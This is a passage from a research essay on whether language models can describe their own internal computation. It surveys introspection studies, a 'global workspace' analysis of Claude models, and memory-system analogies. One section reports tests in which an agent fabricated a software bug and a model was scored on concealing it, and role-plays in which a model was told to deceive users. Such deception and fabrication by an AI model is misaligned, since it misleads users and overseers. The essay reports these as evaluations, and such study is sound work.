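The rival account also has a weakness, because text about a method teaches a model more than how to talk about it. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated which of five million training documents most influenced the answers of two models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. When the models recalled a fact, the influential documents often contained the answer. When they solved simple mathematical problems, the answer was usually absent, and the same documents tended to influence the answers to many problems of the same type. These documents often showed how to solve that type of problem, in words, formulas or code.

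So a model can learn to do something partly from reading how people do it, and the strict claim that explanations teach only explaining is wrong. But Ruis and colleagues studied problems that the models worked through step by step, and worked examples train that written skill. Their result doesn't show that training on a textbook page about carrying builds a carry circuit for sums that a model answers without writing out steps.

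### When training a behaviour changes the self-description

If the gap comes from a missing connection in training, researchers should be able to add that connection. The simplest way to try would be to train only the behaviour and see whether the model can then describe it.

Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Tell Me About Yourself*. They fine-tuned models (trained finished models further on a narrower set of examples) to behave in particular ways without ever describing the behaviour, then asked the models about themselves. Models trained to write insecure code, for example, described their code as insecure. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of these settings on open models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. In one, the model learns to prefer a 50% chance of a large reward to a smaller certain one. In another,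 it learns to write code with security flaws. In the third, it plays a game in which it must get the other player to say a secret word without saying the word itself, and afterwards it has to identify the word.

Bozoukov and colleagues tested how small a change was enough by leaving the original weights fixed and training a tiny addition to a single layer, in which the change to a weight matrix is one column of numbers multiplied by one row. With the best layer for each setting, the models described their trained behaviour correctly in 100% of answers about risk, 85% about code, and 66% and 56% for the two secret words. A much larger addition across all layers did no better on risk or code and somewhat better on the words, at 72% and 68%. Steering, which adds one fixed list of numbers to the model's activations, worked about as well as the tiny addition. Lists learned for risk had little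 effect on answers about code, and vice versa.

This suggests a fairly ordinary reason why a model's behaviour and its description of that behaviour can match. In human text, people who take risks tend to describe themselves as risk-takers, so one change can push a model trained on this text towards both taking risks and saying that it does. Bozoukov and colleagues suspect that such models adopt a "self-aware" persona for one context and have no general awareness of themselves. If so, next-token training does connect behaviour and description wherever human writers connect them. Human writers rarely describe adding by combining a rough estimate with a final digit, which would explain why Haiku's description of how it added did not match its circuit.

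Plunkett and colleagues made the test harder by asking for numbers. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed in five features, such as floor area and ceiling height for condos. For each character, they drew five random weights between −100 and +100 and had the character choose the option with the higher weighted total. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices for each character, 5,000 in all, without showing the models the weights.

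To test what the models had learned, the researchers had them make new choices and calculated the weights those choices implied. These weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the models stated how heavily they weighed each feature, and their statements correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. For the original models, which had not learned the choices, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about what people like in a condo doesn't explain the result.

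Here the researchers trained only the choices, and the models then reported their weights fairly accurately. This is the best evidence against a sharp separation between the two signals. But the task was easy in one respect, because the weights were random and the models had no standard human explanation to fall back on, whereas Haiku had a very familiar one. A correlation of 0.54 also means the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights (0.54² ≈ 0.29).

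Plunkett and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to report the weights of 50 characters and tested them on the other 50, where the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also helped with 100 new characters whose preferences the models had to imagine. There, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This result is harder to interpret, since choices and reports that both follow common sense will agree without any self-knowledge.

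Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models examine anything when they report their weights. Fine-tuning on choices may also have made the models inclined to state matching weights. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, make the same distinction between a model's stored knowledge about itself and observation of its processing at the time. A person may have learned long ago that they are impatient, and can say so without noticing any impatience at that moment.

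### Taking the explanation from experiments on the model

A more direct way to connect the signals is to change the source of the training explanations. People write the explanations in ordinary text, but Li and colleagues took theirs from experiments on the model itself and then fine-tuned the model to produce them.

Researchers trained explainer models on three kinds of question. The first asked what kind of text activates a given feature inside the model, and the explainer received the feature's list of numbers as part of its input. The second asked what happens when activations are replaced. For example, if the model is completing "Paris is the capital of" and researchers insert activations from the same sentence about Rome, will the answer change, and to what? The third concerned the effect of hints. Before training, Qwen3-8B described the outcome exactly right for 5.0% of the replacements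 and 8.9% of the hints. After training on tens of thousands of examples, it reached 64.0% and 83.4%.

This shows that the model lacked the words for information it could already access, at least when the question included the relevant activations or the full text. A modest amount of training on true explanations taught it to use that information. But the questions were about single features or single changes, not the sequence of steps that leads to an answer. Li and colleagues also kept the original model fixed while they trained a copy to explain it, so strictly speaking the copy was describing itself as it was before that training.

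### An outsider trained on the same data

A model that reports its own behaviour correctly may have learned facts about itself from the training examples, as an outsider could. Nisbett and Wilson used outsiders to find out whether people's reports drew on anything private. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) adapted this control to test language models for privileged access, which is information a system has about its own states that an outside observer of its inputs and outputs lacks.

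In this test, researchers fine-tune two models on the same facts about the first model's behaviour. Both then predict how the first model will behave in new cases. If the first model predicts more accurately, its advantage can't come from the training data, because the second model had the same data.

Binder and colleagues trained models to predict properties of their own or another model's answers, such as the second character or whether the answer would be an even number, without any written reasoning. They trained on about 30,000 examples and tested on types of prompt that they had kept out of training. Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. More data did not close the gap, since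 GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o further to change its behaviour, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

Binder and colleagues think that the model may simulate itself, working out its answer internally and then reading off the property it was asked about. To predict the second character of its completion of "Near the summits of Mount", it would arrive at "Fuji" and report "u". The model would then be using the same computation that produces its answer, and Singh and colleagues accept that this would count as privileged access. But it would give the model access only to what it would answer, not to how it would reach that answer. A model with this ability could correctly predict that its answer to 36+59 would end in 5 and still wrongly claim to have carried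 the 1.

The self-advantage also disappeared on a task closer to explanation, which was to predict whether a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would sway Llama. Llama was right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right 76.5% of the time after training on the same facts about Llama.

A deeper objection is that a model may be its own best predictor only because no other model is as similar to it, even if it has no special access to itself. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this on 21 open models without fine-tuning. They measured each model's preference between a grammatical sentence and a faulty one from the probabilities it gave to the two sentences, and then asked it which sentence was better. They then compared each model's answers with its own probabilities and with those of every other model. The 21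 models included some nearly identical pairs, such as versions of one model that had started training from different random numbers.

A model's answers matched its own probabilities better than they matched those of very different models. But they matched the probabilities of nearly identical models about as well as its own, and once Song and colleagues controlled for similarity, being the same model made no further difference. The answers and the probabilities were both usually right, but they agreed only weakly with each other, which fits the idea that a model learns to judge sentences and to produce them from different signals.

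Li and colleagues found the same pattern in trained explanations. They trained several models to describe the features of Llama-3.1-8B, and a judge scored the descriptions out of 100. Llama-3.1-8B itself scored 76.2, and two close relatives, Llama-3-8B and the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, did no worse, at 77.0 and 77.1. Qwen3-8B, from another company, scored 70.3. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9, but this rose to 74.1 when the researchers first trained a translation between its activations and those of the smaller model. Models explained the features better when their internal representations were similar to those of Llama-3.1-8B, and a model's own representations are just the most similar ones.

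Even if all of this is true, models could still have some access to themselves, because a near-twin shares much of a model's machinery and so isn't an ordinary outsider. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) takes this middle position. On its reading, models predict themselves better than they predict others because each can use its own learned abstractions, but the experiments don't show that a model is aware of how it processes anything. This also fits Binder's result well. The objection is more damaging to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which found that a model's own explanations helped others predict its behaviour more than explanations written by other models, including stronger ones. Those other models all came from different families, so similarity could explain the advantage.

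The strongest negative result comes from *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026). Most earlier work on explanation had relied on planted hints, but these researchers studied odd behaviour that arises by itself. In one case, the open model Gemma-3-27B explained a short program and misstated the range of numbers that a function would return in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's two parameters were named max and min. When the researchers renamed them a and b, the error appeared once in 30 attempts. An AI agent searched for thousands of such behaviours and tested possible causes by editing the prompt. Each edit became a yes-or-no question about whether it would change the behaviour. The correct answer was "yes" if the edit shifted the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if it shifted the rate by at most 15.

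Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on nearly 37,000 of these questions about itself. It improved substantially, including on prompts from a different source and on planted hints it had not seen in training. They then ran the outsider test, training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each on questions about itself and on questions about the other. In both cases the cross-trained model did as well as the self-trained one. Because the two models come from different families, the result can't be explained by nearly identical models sharing the same internal mechanisms. Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on the target and saw only the conversation and the question, also did about as well as the trained models.

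This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who used a very similar pair of models and found a large self-advantage on hints, 83.4% against 58.1%. The results probably differ because Li and colleagues also asked for the answer the model would give without the hint, which Qwen can find by answering the question itself. Karvonen and colleagues showed the model its actual response and asked only for a yes or no, which mostly requires judging what kind of edit would matter. Binder and colleagues' questions about being swayed were of this second type, and there too an outside model did just as well. So far, the advantage appears mainly when a model has to predict its own output, and it tends to vanish when the model has to identify what its behaviour depends on.

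### Explanations that follow a changing model

The comparison with other models doesn't show whether a model trained on explanations is still reciting them or now bases its reports on what it does, which matters for the two-signals argument. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell these apart in *Introspective Coupling*. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its own behaviour, taken from a snapshot before training. The training itself changed the model's behaviour slightly. Where the new behaviour differs from the snapshot, a model that recites will describe the old behaviour.

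Guo and colleagues trained the model with both the usual −log p loss on the words of the explanation and a penalty for answering ordinary questions differently from the snapshot. In cases where the old and new behaviour disagreed, the model's explanations fitted the new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgments of people's stories, and 63% for refusals of requests, even though every explanation it had learned from described the old behaviour. Without the penalty, the model drifted further and its explanations fitted the snapshot better than the new behaviour.

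They also replaced activations at many places in the network and measured the effect on the answer and on the explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. Replacements that changed the answer more therefore tended to change the explanation more, which suggests that the explanation had come to reuse some of the computation behind the answer. They propose that this happens when the training explanations stay close enough to the model's current behaviour. Explanations from a different model with similar behaviour could work too. However, one of their experiments, which varied the speed of learning, went against this account, so other conditions probably matter as well.

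Nothing in ordinary next-token training would lead a model to this result for addition, because textbooks describe the carry method no matter how the model adds. Guo and colleagues got the result by giving the model explanations that had been true of it and keeping its behaviour close to what those explanations described. But the explanations concern which parts of a prompt affect an answer, and none of the studies here trained a model to describe the steps it uses to add.

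## A third view: reportable and automatic processing instead of two memories

Supporters of the analogy attribute the gap between explaining and doing to storage, and their opponents attribute it to training. A third view starts from the fact that people can report some of what goes on in their heads, such as a plan for dinner, but most of it runs automatically, such as the muscle adjustments that keep them upright. On this view, a model can likewise report on only a small part of its processing. This division concerns how a system uses information, so it doesn't require two memories. Cohen and Squire's account already contained half of this idea, since they described declarative memory as open to conscious recollection.

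The main evidence comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, Anthropic, July 2026). The study tested a theory of consciousness, so applying its results to explain-execute gaps takes some inference.

### Global workspace theory

Bernard Baars published the theory in 1988. It describes the brain as a set of specialised processors, for vision or movement for example, that work in parallel and mostly in isolation. In this account, information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all the processors can read. The workspace holds little at a time, so information competes to get in. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who developed the theory further, explain it in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of three responses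 that Anthropic invited.

"Conscious" is used here in the narrow sense that philosophers call access consciousness, meaning that information is available for reasoning, controlling action and report. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences. They look in models for five properties that such information has in people. A person can put it into words, call it to mind on purpose, reason with it step by step and use it for many different tasks, and routine processing carries on without it.

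### The Jacobian lens

To find this kind of information in Claude, Gurnee and colleagues looked for activations that make the model more likely to say a particular word at some point, even if not immediately.

Let h(ℓ, t) be the activations at layer ℓ and text position t. A small change to them passes through the later layers and, through attention, to later positions, so it alters the last layer's activations, h(last, t′), at position t and every position after it. If the change is small enough, its effect is proportional to it and can be described by a table of numbers called a Jacobian matrix. Each entry gives how much one number in the last layer changes per unit change in one number in layer ℓ.

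On a single text, the Jacobian mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with whatever that text happens to call for. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged it over all pairs of positions in 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

J(ℓ) = E[∂h(last, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)], with t′ ≥ t

Here E stands for the average and the fraction is the Jacobian. Averaging preserves the effect of an activation that makes the model more likely to say "France" in texts about wine, war and football, but mostly removes an effect that depends on an odd feature of one text.

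To read the activations h at layer ℓ, they multiply them by this average and then apply the model's own last step:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) · h))

The function norm rescales the numbers, W is the fixed matrix that gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that these activations dispose the model to say. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J(ℓ) and so treats every layer as if it represented information the same way the last layer does. The logit lens works well in late layers but gives mostly noise in earlier ones.

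The product of W and J(ℓ) also gives one direction in the activations for each token, which Gurnee and colleagues call a J-lens vector. There are so many of these vectors that together they could build almost any activation, so the J-space contains only what a few of them, usually no more than 25, can build with positive weights. It never accounts for more than a tenth of the variance in the activations, and it has meaningful content only in the middle of the network, from about 38% to 92% of its depth. The units that carry the J-space also carry everything outside it, so it isn't a separate compartment.

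### Tests of the five properties

Most of the experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, and most depend on one intervention. The researchers measure how strongly the activations point along the J-lens vectors of two words, swap the two values, leave everything else unchanged and let the model continue.

To test reporting, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" stood out in the lens just before the model answered, and when they swapped the Soccer vector for the Rugby vector, it answered "Rugby". That alone is weak evidence, because they had chosen the vectors for their effect on words. So they also split the model's full activation pattern for each concept into the part inside the J-space, which held only 6–7% of the variance, and the rest. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials,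 compared with 5% for a swap of equal size in the rest. A concept-injection test gave a similar result. In this test, adapted from earlier work such as *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers add a concept's pattern to the activations and ask the model what it notices.

The model can also control what is in its J-space, though imperfectly. When it was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" ranked first in the lens. When it was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared and then, in later layers, "seven". But telling the model not to think about something left it in the J-space about as often as merely mentioning it did. The instructions changed little outside the J-space. When the model had to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, "python" rose in the lens, but a separate measure of the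 programming language, computed from the rest of the activations, hardly changed.

One test of internal reasoning used a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the lens although it was in neither the question nor the answer, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions of this type, such swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swaps of the answer, which is evidence against the possibility that the spider vector simply contained some of the "8".

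Flexible use was less reliable. One swap of France for China gave the right new answer for the capital, the language and the continent. But across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 swaps worked, or 101 at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 swaps between countries worked, and none of the 48 between numbers did.

The tests of selectivity matter most for explain-execute gaps, because they compare using information with reporting it. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model a Spanish passage and swapped its internal representation of Spanish for that of French. When asked to name the language, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general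 readers, compares this to the way people speak grammatically without thinking about grammar.

A second experiment used line length. To break lines in the right place, a model has to keep track of how many characters each line contains. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens, and replacing every count in the forties with one in the sixties didn't move the breaks. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared, the model answered 46, and the same swap changed its answer to 65. The results were consistent across eleven passages.

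This is the closest match in the study to a skill that runs without description, but it differs from amnesia. The patient G.P. could not describe what he had learned however the experimenters asked, whereas the model could report the count when asked. The question may have prompted the model to count afresh, though, rather than to report a count it was already using.

### What the model can do without its J-space

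Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed the J-space more broadly. They removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position over a band of layers, but kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens to avoid blocking what it was about to say.

| Little affected, even by the strongest suppression | Reduced to well below the intact Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Trivia questions with free answers |
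| Finding an answer within a passage | Summarising a passage |
| Judging sentiment and grammatical acceptability | Translation |
| Picking the odd one out | Completing analogies, decoding a cipher, writing sonnets |
| | Two-step reasoning, which fell to near zero |

The model could still pick out a fact from a list of options but was much worse at producing one unprompted, and it kept its fluency but lost much of its skill at translation. The columns therefore don't separate facts from skills, as they would if the model had a separate memory for each kind of knowledge.

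The results in the table may have another explanation. Most of the tasks the model could still do require it to choose or copy an answer, while the tasks it failed require it to compose one. Despite the precaution, removing directions tied to words may partly damage the model's ability to produce answers. The researchers' contrast between flexible and automatic processing still better explains the results on the two-step questions, because their answers are often a single word.

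### Arithmetic

Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and it correctly answered 49. The lens's top result was 21 at first, then 42 in later layers, and 49 only in the final layers. Interventions that didn't use the lens located the three results at the same depths.

Researchers changed the intermediate results in Sonnet 4.5. Replacing 21 with 63 led the model to answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7, while replacing 42 with 63 led it to answer 70, which is 63 + 7. The model was therefore using each number in further calculation, not just repeating it. It had also combined "× 2" into a single idea, "doubled", and when the researchers replaced this with "tripled", the answer became 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7.

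But swapping the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect. The first addition took place outside the J-space, and only its result, 21, entered. Haiku's sum of 36 and 59 could work the same way, so that Haiku can report the total but not the method. Dehaene and Naccache make this link, comparing Haiku's false explanation to the stories people invent about their own mental processes, though they add that the parallel is not yet well documented. Gurnee and colleagues didn't examine the J-space while a model explained a sum.

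They did use the lens on the weights of components that add two-digit numbers. One of these responds to totals ending in 95. The lens showed numbers ending in 5 and numbers near 95 on its input side, and 95 itself on its output side. This looks much like the point in Haiku's circuit where the rough estimate is combined with the final digit. It shows what the component does, but it is no evidence that the model could report it. It is also unclear why all 48 number swaps failed. The model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

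On school mathematics problems, suppressing the J-space did much less damage when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The researchers think writing out the steps replaces some of what the model would otherwise have to hold in the J-space.

### Training what a model would say if interrupted

If a model reasons silently with representations of things it might say, changing what it would say should change how it acts, even when nobody asks it to say anything. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with a method they call counterfactual reflection training.

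The researchers gave Haiku 4.5 ten thousand tasks, cut off each attempt at a random point and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The model could see twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document of principles for its models, while it wrote its answer. The researchers then deleted the principles from the text and trained the model on the answer alone. No training example rewarded it for acting differently in the task itself.

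They tested the trained model without interrupting it. In one test, the model had to summarise the progress of an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had planted one, and then take over from it. A second model scored the summaries from 0 (admits the fabrication) to 1 (presents the bug as real), and the average fell from 0.25 to 0.07. In the other test, 100 role-plays gave the model hidden instructions to deceive a user, and a similar score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

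After training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared more in the J-space while the model read the test prompts. On the first test, removing 176 directions for such words returned the trained model's score to 0.22 and left the untrained model's at 0.25. On the second test, removing 63 of these directions undid only part of the gain from training, raising the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23 and the untrained model's from 0.38 to 0.48.

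Attention is a plausible mechanism for this effect. The later answer uses the keys and values of earlier positions, so training on the answer also adjusts how the model processes the earlier text. The model's next action in the task uses the same activations.

We would not expect this result if a model had two sealed memories, one for its principles and one for the basis of its actions, because practice at stating the principles would then improve only the statements. Few psychologists would defend sealed memories in people either, since practising a task can turn an explicit strategy into a routine, but here the model practised only stating the principles. Like Ruis and colleagues' finding about training documents, the result also counts against the strict claim that explanations teach a model only to explain.

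In *External commentary*, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, liked the experiment but thought that various theories of how models work could have motivated it, so it is weak evidence for this one. Honesty is also a favourable case for the method, because human writers constantly connect stating a principle with acting on it. The researchers didn't try the method on a skill like adding, where text about the skill has little to do with the circuit that performs it.

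### Limits and criticism

The lens can show only concepts that are single tokens. "Blackmail" appears as the fragment "black", and a concept with no short name may not appear at all. Gurnee and colleagues built an extension for longer words, but it has other faults, such as jumping ahead to the answer in early layers. The lens also lists concepts without showing how they relate.

A more serious problem for the third view is that the researchers can't predict which tasks will need the J-space. They suggest a working definition in which a model's processing is "automatic" if it doesn't depend on the J-space. Under that definition, it is circular to say that a process doesn't use the J-space because it is automatic. The view needs a separate sign of automaticity, such as how often a task occurs in the training text.

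Claude also differs from the brain that the theory describes. In the brain, signals loop back and keep a thought going, but a forward pass runs in one direction through a fixed number of layers. A transformer lacks clearly separate input processors for a workspace to connect. The researchers reply that depth may substitute for the loops, and that a model can extend its thinking by writing tokens and reading them back. Dehaene and Naccache accept much of this and call the finding a landmark, though they have an interest in the theory, which they helped build. They also note that 25 concepts is far more than the three or four items usually estimated for human working memory. In a later test, only about six unrelated words from a list were present at once, and one or two in any single layer.

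Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, distinguish three claims that the word "workspace" combines. They find strong evidence that some representations are privileged, meaning open to report and flexible use. They are less sure that these representations form one connected stream, and even less sure that the stream has the structure workspace theory describes. The lens selects representations for their effect on later words, so their wide influence could partly be a result of that selection. The first and weakest claim is enough to account for explain-execute gaps.

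Nanda and two colleagues repeated parts of the study on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. Swaps changed what the model reported, though weakly, and the tests on translation and on spotting typing errors worked. The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, and on two-step questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that the two-step questions were too easy, and that the poetry and arithmetic tests failed because the model was too weak or the team made mistakes. So far, the arithmetic result, which matters most here, has been found only in Anthropic's own models.

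### How it compares with the other two views

Like the supporters of the analogy, Gurnee and colleagues find a division inside the model that affects what it can report. But information can cross this division when the task changes, as the line lengths did, and facts and skills lie on both sides of it. The view also explains how a model can do something it can't describe more easily than how it can describe something it can't do. It might also account for the decimal error, if reciting the rule is routine but applying it means keeping track of several results at once. Claude Sonnet 4 did get the comparison right when it wrote out the steps, but the researchers didn't test this explanation.

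The third view fits more easily with the account based on training signals, since both allow a single set of weights to do everything. Imitation explains why Haiku described the school method, and a calculation outside the J-space explains why it had nothing more accurate to report.

The two accounts predict different explanations when a step is in the J-space. Suppose researchers replaced "doubled" with "tripled" in the J-space during the longer sum and then asked the model how it got 70. A model that is only imitating textbooks should say that it multiplied by 2, as the problem instructs, while one that can report what is in its J-space might say that it tripled the number. Gurnee and colleagues made this swap and recorded the new answer, but they didn't ask the model to explain it.

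## Does a transformer keep facts and skills in separate places?

Some parts of a transformer learn facts more readily and others learn skills more readily, although they all belong to one network with one set of weights. Psychologists still argue about how separate the brain systems for facts and skills are in people. Both points weaken the objection that the analogy fails because people have separate systems for facts and skills and transformers do not.

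### How separate the human systems are

In *Know-how, intellectualism, and memory systems* (2019), the philosopher De Brigard questions what he calls the standard model of memory, which he thinks is probably wrong. According to this model, people need the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, to form memories of facts and events, but not to learn skills. Textbooks usually treat this division as settled. De Brigard bases part of his case on a closer look at H.M., the patient who learned mirror drawing without remembering that he had practised.

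H.M. did badly at several other skills. In one task he had to find the correct path across a ten-by-ten grid of metal bolts by touching them with a stylus. Healthy people learned the path in about 17 trials, with about 92 errors. H.M. still had not learned it after 215 trials and 2,877 errors, when the researchers gave up. On a much smaller grid he needed 155 trials, while healthy people needed fewer than 20. He then could not apply what he had learned to a slightly longer path that included the first one. He got better at holding a stylus on a moving target, but stopped improving at about half the level healthy people reached. Of the motor tasks De Brigard reviews, H.M. matched healthy people only on mirror drawing and tapping out a sequence.

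He also learned some facts. In a 2004 experiment he saw pairs of names and had to say which one belonged to a famous person. He was right 92% of the time for people who became famous before his surgery and 88% for those who became famous after it, and he could give precise details about twelve of the later group. De Brigard also describes three people whose hippocampus was damaged in childhood. They could hardly form memories of events, yet they learned facts well enough to finish school.

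Even the classic result that amnesic patients learn forecasting tasks normally depends on how soon they hear whether they were right. Delaying this feedback from one second to eight impairs their learning.

Defenders of the standard model can reply that finding a path through a grid mostly requires remembering the path, so it was never a pure test of skill. De Brigard answers that "skill" would then mean little more than whatever amnesic patients can learn. His complaint about the definition is fair, but his evidence counts less against the weaker claim that amnesic and Parkinson's patients have different problems. H.M., who was amnesic, learned mirror drawing, and the Parkinson's patients who failed the weather task remembered their training session.

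### One memory or several

*Dissociations Between Categorization and Recognition in Amnesic and Normal Individuals* (Nosofsky and Zaki, 1998) goes further and explains the patients' results with a single memory system. Amnesic patients can learn to sort items into a category about as well as healthy people, but are poor at recognising which items they have already seen. Nosofsky and Zaki's model stores every example and judges a new item by its similarity to the stored ones. To represent amnesia, they lowered one setting, the precision with which memory distinguishes similar items. Less precise memory is still good enough for sorting, because a new item resembles many members of its category at once, but it is much less useful for deciding whether one has seen that exact item before. They also tested healthy people after varying delays, and the results closely matched those of the earlier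 patients and controls.

This explains why a patient might sort well and recognise badly, but a double dissociation also needs the reverse. One candidate is M.S., who had his right occipital lobe, at the back of the brain, surgically removed. De Brigard reports that M.S. scored normally on memory tests but showed no visual priming, in which people process an item more easily because they saw it earlier. Amnesic patients show the opposite pattern. According to Berry et al. (2008), Kinder and Shanks reproduced both patterns by simulating a network with only one memory representation for priming and recognition. *Are there multiple memory systems?* (Shanks and Berry, 2012) makes a wider case for a single system, citing studies of amnesia and ageing.

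Some researchers still defend separate systems for implicit and explicit learning. Smith (2008) offers evidence against five criticisms, including Nosofsky and Zaki's, of the claim that people can learn categories implicitly. Reber (2013) finds a common store hard to reconcile with evidence from patients who lose explicit memory but can still learn implicitly. However, Reber accepts that damage to the medial temporal lobe sometimes impairs implicit learning, so the two systems may not be cleanly separated in the brain.

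Brain regions most likely specialise to some degree and often work together. A transformer would not need to keep facts and skills completely separate to resemble the brain in this respect.

### A double dissociation in a network without modules

Computer models also show how far a double dissociation can mislead, because their builders know how many systems the models contain. *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) uses a network that reads words aloud to simulate a contrast between two real patients. One read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, and the other read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. By the usual reasoning, this contrast implies that the brain has a separate module for each type of word.

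As Bullinaria describes it in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, the network turns the letters of a word into a meaning, and the meaning into a pronunciation. A meaning is a pattern over 98 units, each of which stands for one feature, and a set of "clean-up" units pulls a rough pattern towards the correct one. Concrete words have more features than abstract ones, so the clean-up units help them more, while abstract words rely more on the direct route from the letters. The network lost mostly abstract words when Plaut cut connections near the letters, and mostly concrete words when he cut connections to the clean-up units, even though it uses both sets of connections for both types of word.

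Bullinaria reasonably objects that the dispute is largely about the word "module", since the two damaged places do contribute differently to the two types of word. The double dissociation correctly indicated that the network had two parts with different jobs, but it would be a mistake to conclude that one part was for concrete words and the other for abstract words.

A double dissociation can arise without damage in two different places. McClelland and Lupyan, in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, trained a single network to form the past tense of English verbs, both regular ones such as "liked" and exceptions. The intact network got every verb right. They then trained it again with one of two handicaps. With 80% of its connections missing from the start, it got 75% of regular verbs right but only 22% of exceptions. With its connections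 intact but the "-ed" ending missed in 60% of its training examples, as a child with a hearing difficulty might miss it, the network got 38% of regular verbs right and 97% of exceptions. One half of the double dissociation therefore came from the training signal, which opponents of the analogy also see as the source of the gap between explaining and doing.

Apparent double dissociations can also arise by chance. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* reports them in a network with a single mechanism and attributes them to ordinary variation in its performance. A researcher who picks the most striking cases may find opposite patterns by luck. Bullinaria warns that this is mainly a danger in small networks, where one unit can matter so much that it acts as a module by itself, and that such effects disappear as networks get larger.

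### Training one part of a transformer at a time

Researchers can run a version of the psychologists' test on a transformer and choose exactly what to change. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity*, using a transformer with 25 million weights and two artificial tasks they call declarative and procedural.

In the declarative task, the model memorised random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Because the sequences have no pattern, the model can only predict the next token by having stored it. A random token from this vocabulary carries log₂ 2048 = 11 bits of information, so the researchers could measure how much the model had stored about each sequence:

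bits stored = 63 × 11 + Σ log₂ p

Here p is the probability the model gives to each correct token after the first, and a negative total counts as zero. A model that gives each of these tokens a probability of 1 scores 693 bits, and one that gives each a probability of one half scores 630.

The procedural task was to search a graph, a set of 32 points joined by lines. The model received a description of the graph, a starting point and a target, and had to list, in order, the lines the search follows. Breadth-first search explores all the neighbours of the starting point, then their neighbours, and so on. Depth-first search follows one path as far as it goes before backing up to try another. The test graphs were new to the model, and an answer counted only if the whole list was right.

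The researchers first trained the whole network on breadth-first search and on 196,000 random sequences, a number they chose to fill the model's memory. The network reached 93.25% accuracy on the search and stored 3.6 bits per weight, roughly two-thirds of the information in the sequences. They then froze all but one part of the network and trained that part on either depth-first search or a new set of sequences.

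The researchers divided attention into two parts: the query and key weights, which control where each position reads from, and the value and output weights, which control what it brings back. The MLP layers have nearly four times as many weights as either part, so the researchers also trained a subset of the MLP weights the same size as one attention part.

| Part trained | Accuracy on the new search | Old sequences kept | New sequences stored, in bits per trained weight | Old search kept, token by token |
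|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys | about 91.2% | 54% | 1.54 | 22.8% |
| Values and outputs | about 91.2% | 19% | 2.30 | almost none |
| All MLP weights | 90.5% | 28% | 2.80 | 49.0% |
| Equal-sized share of MLP weights | about 86% | 39% | 2.70 | 59.5% |

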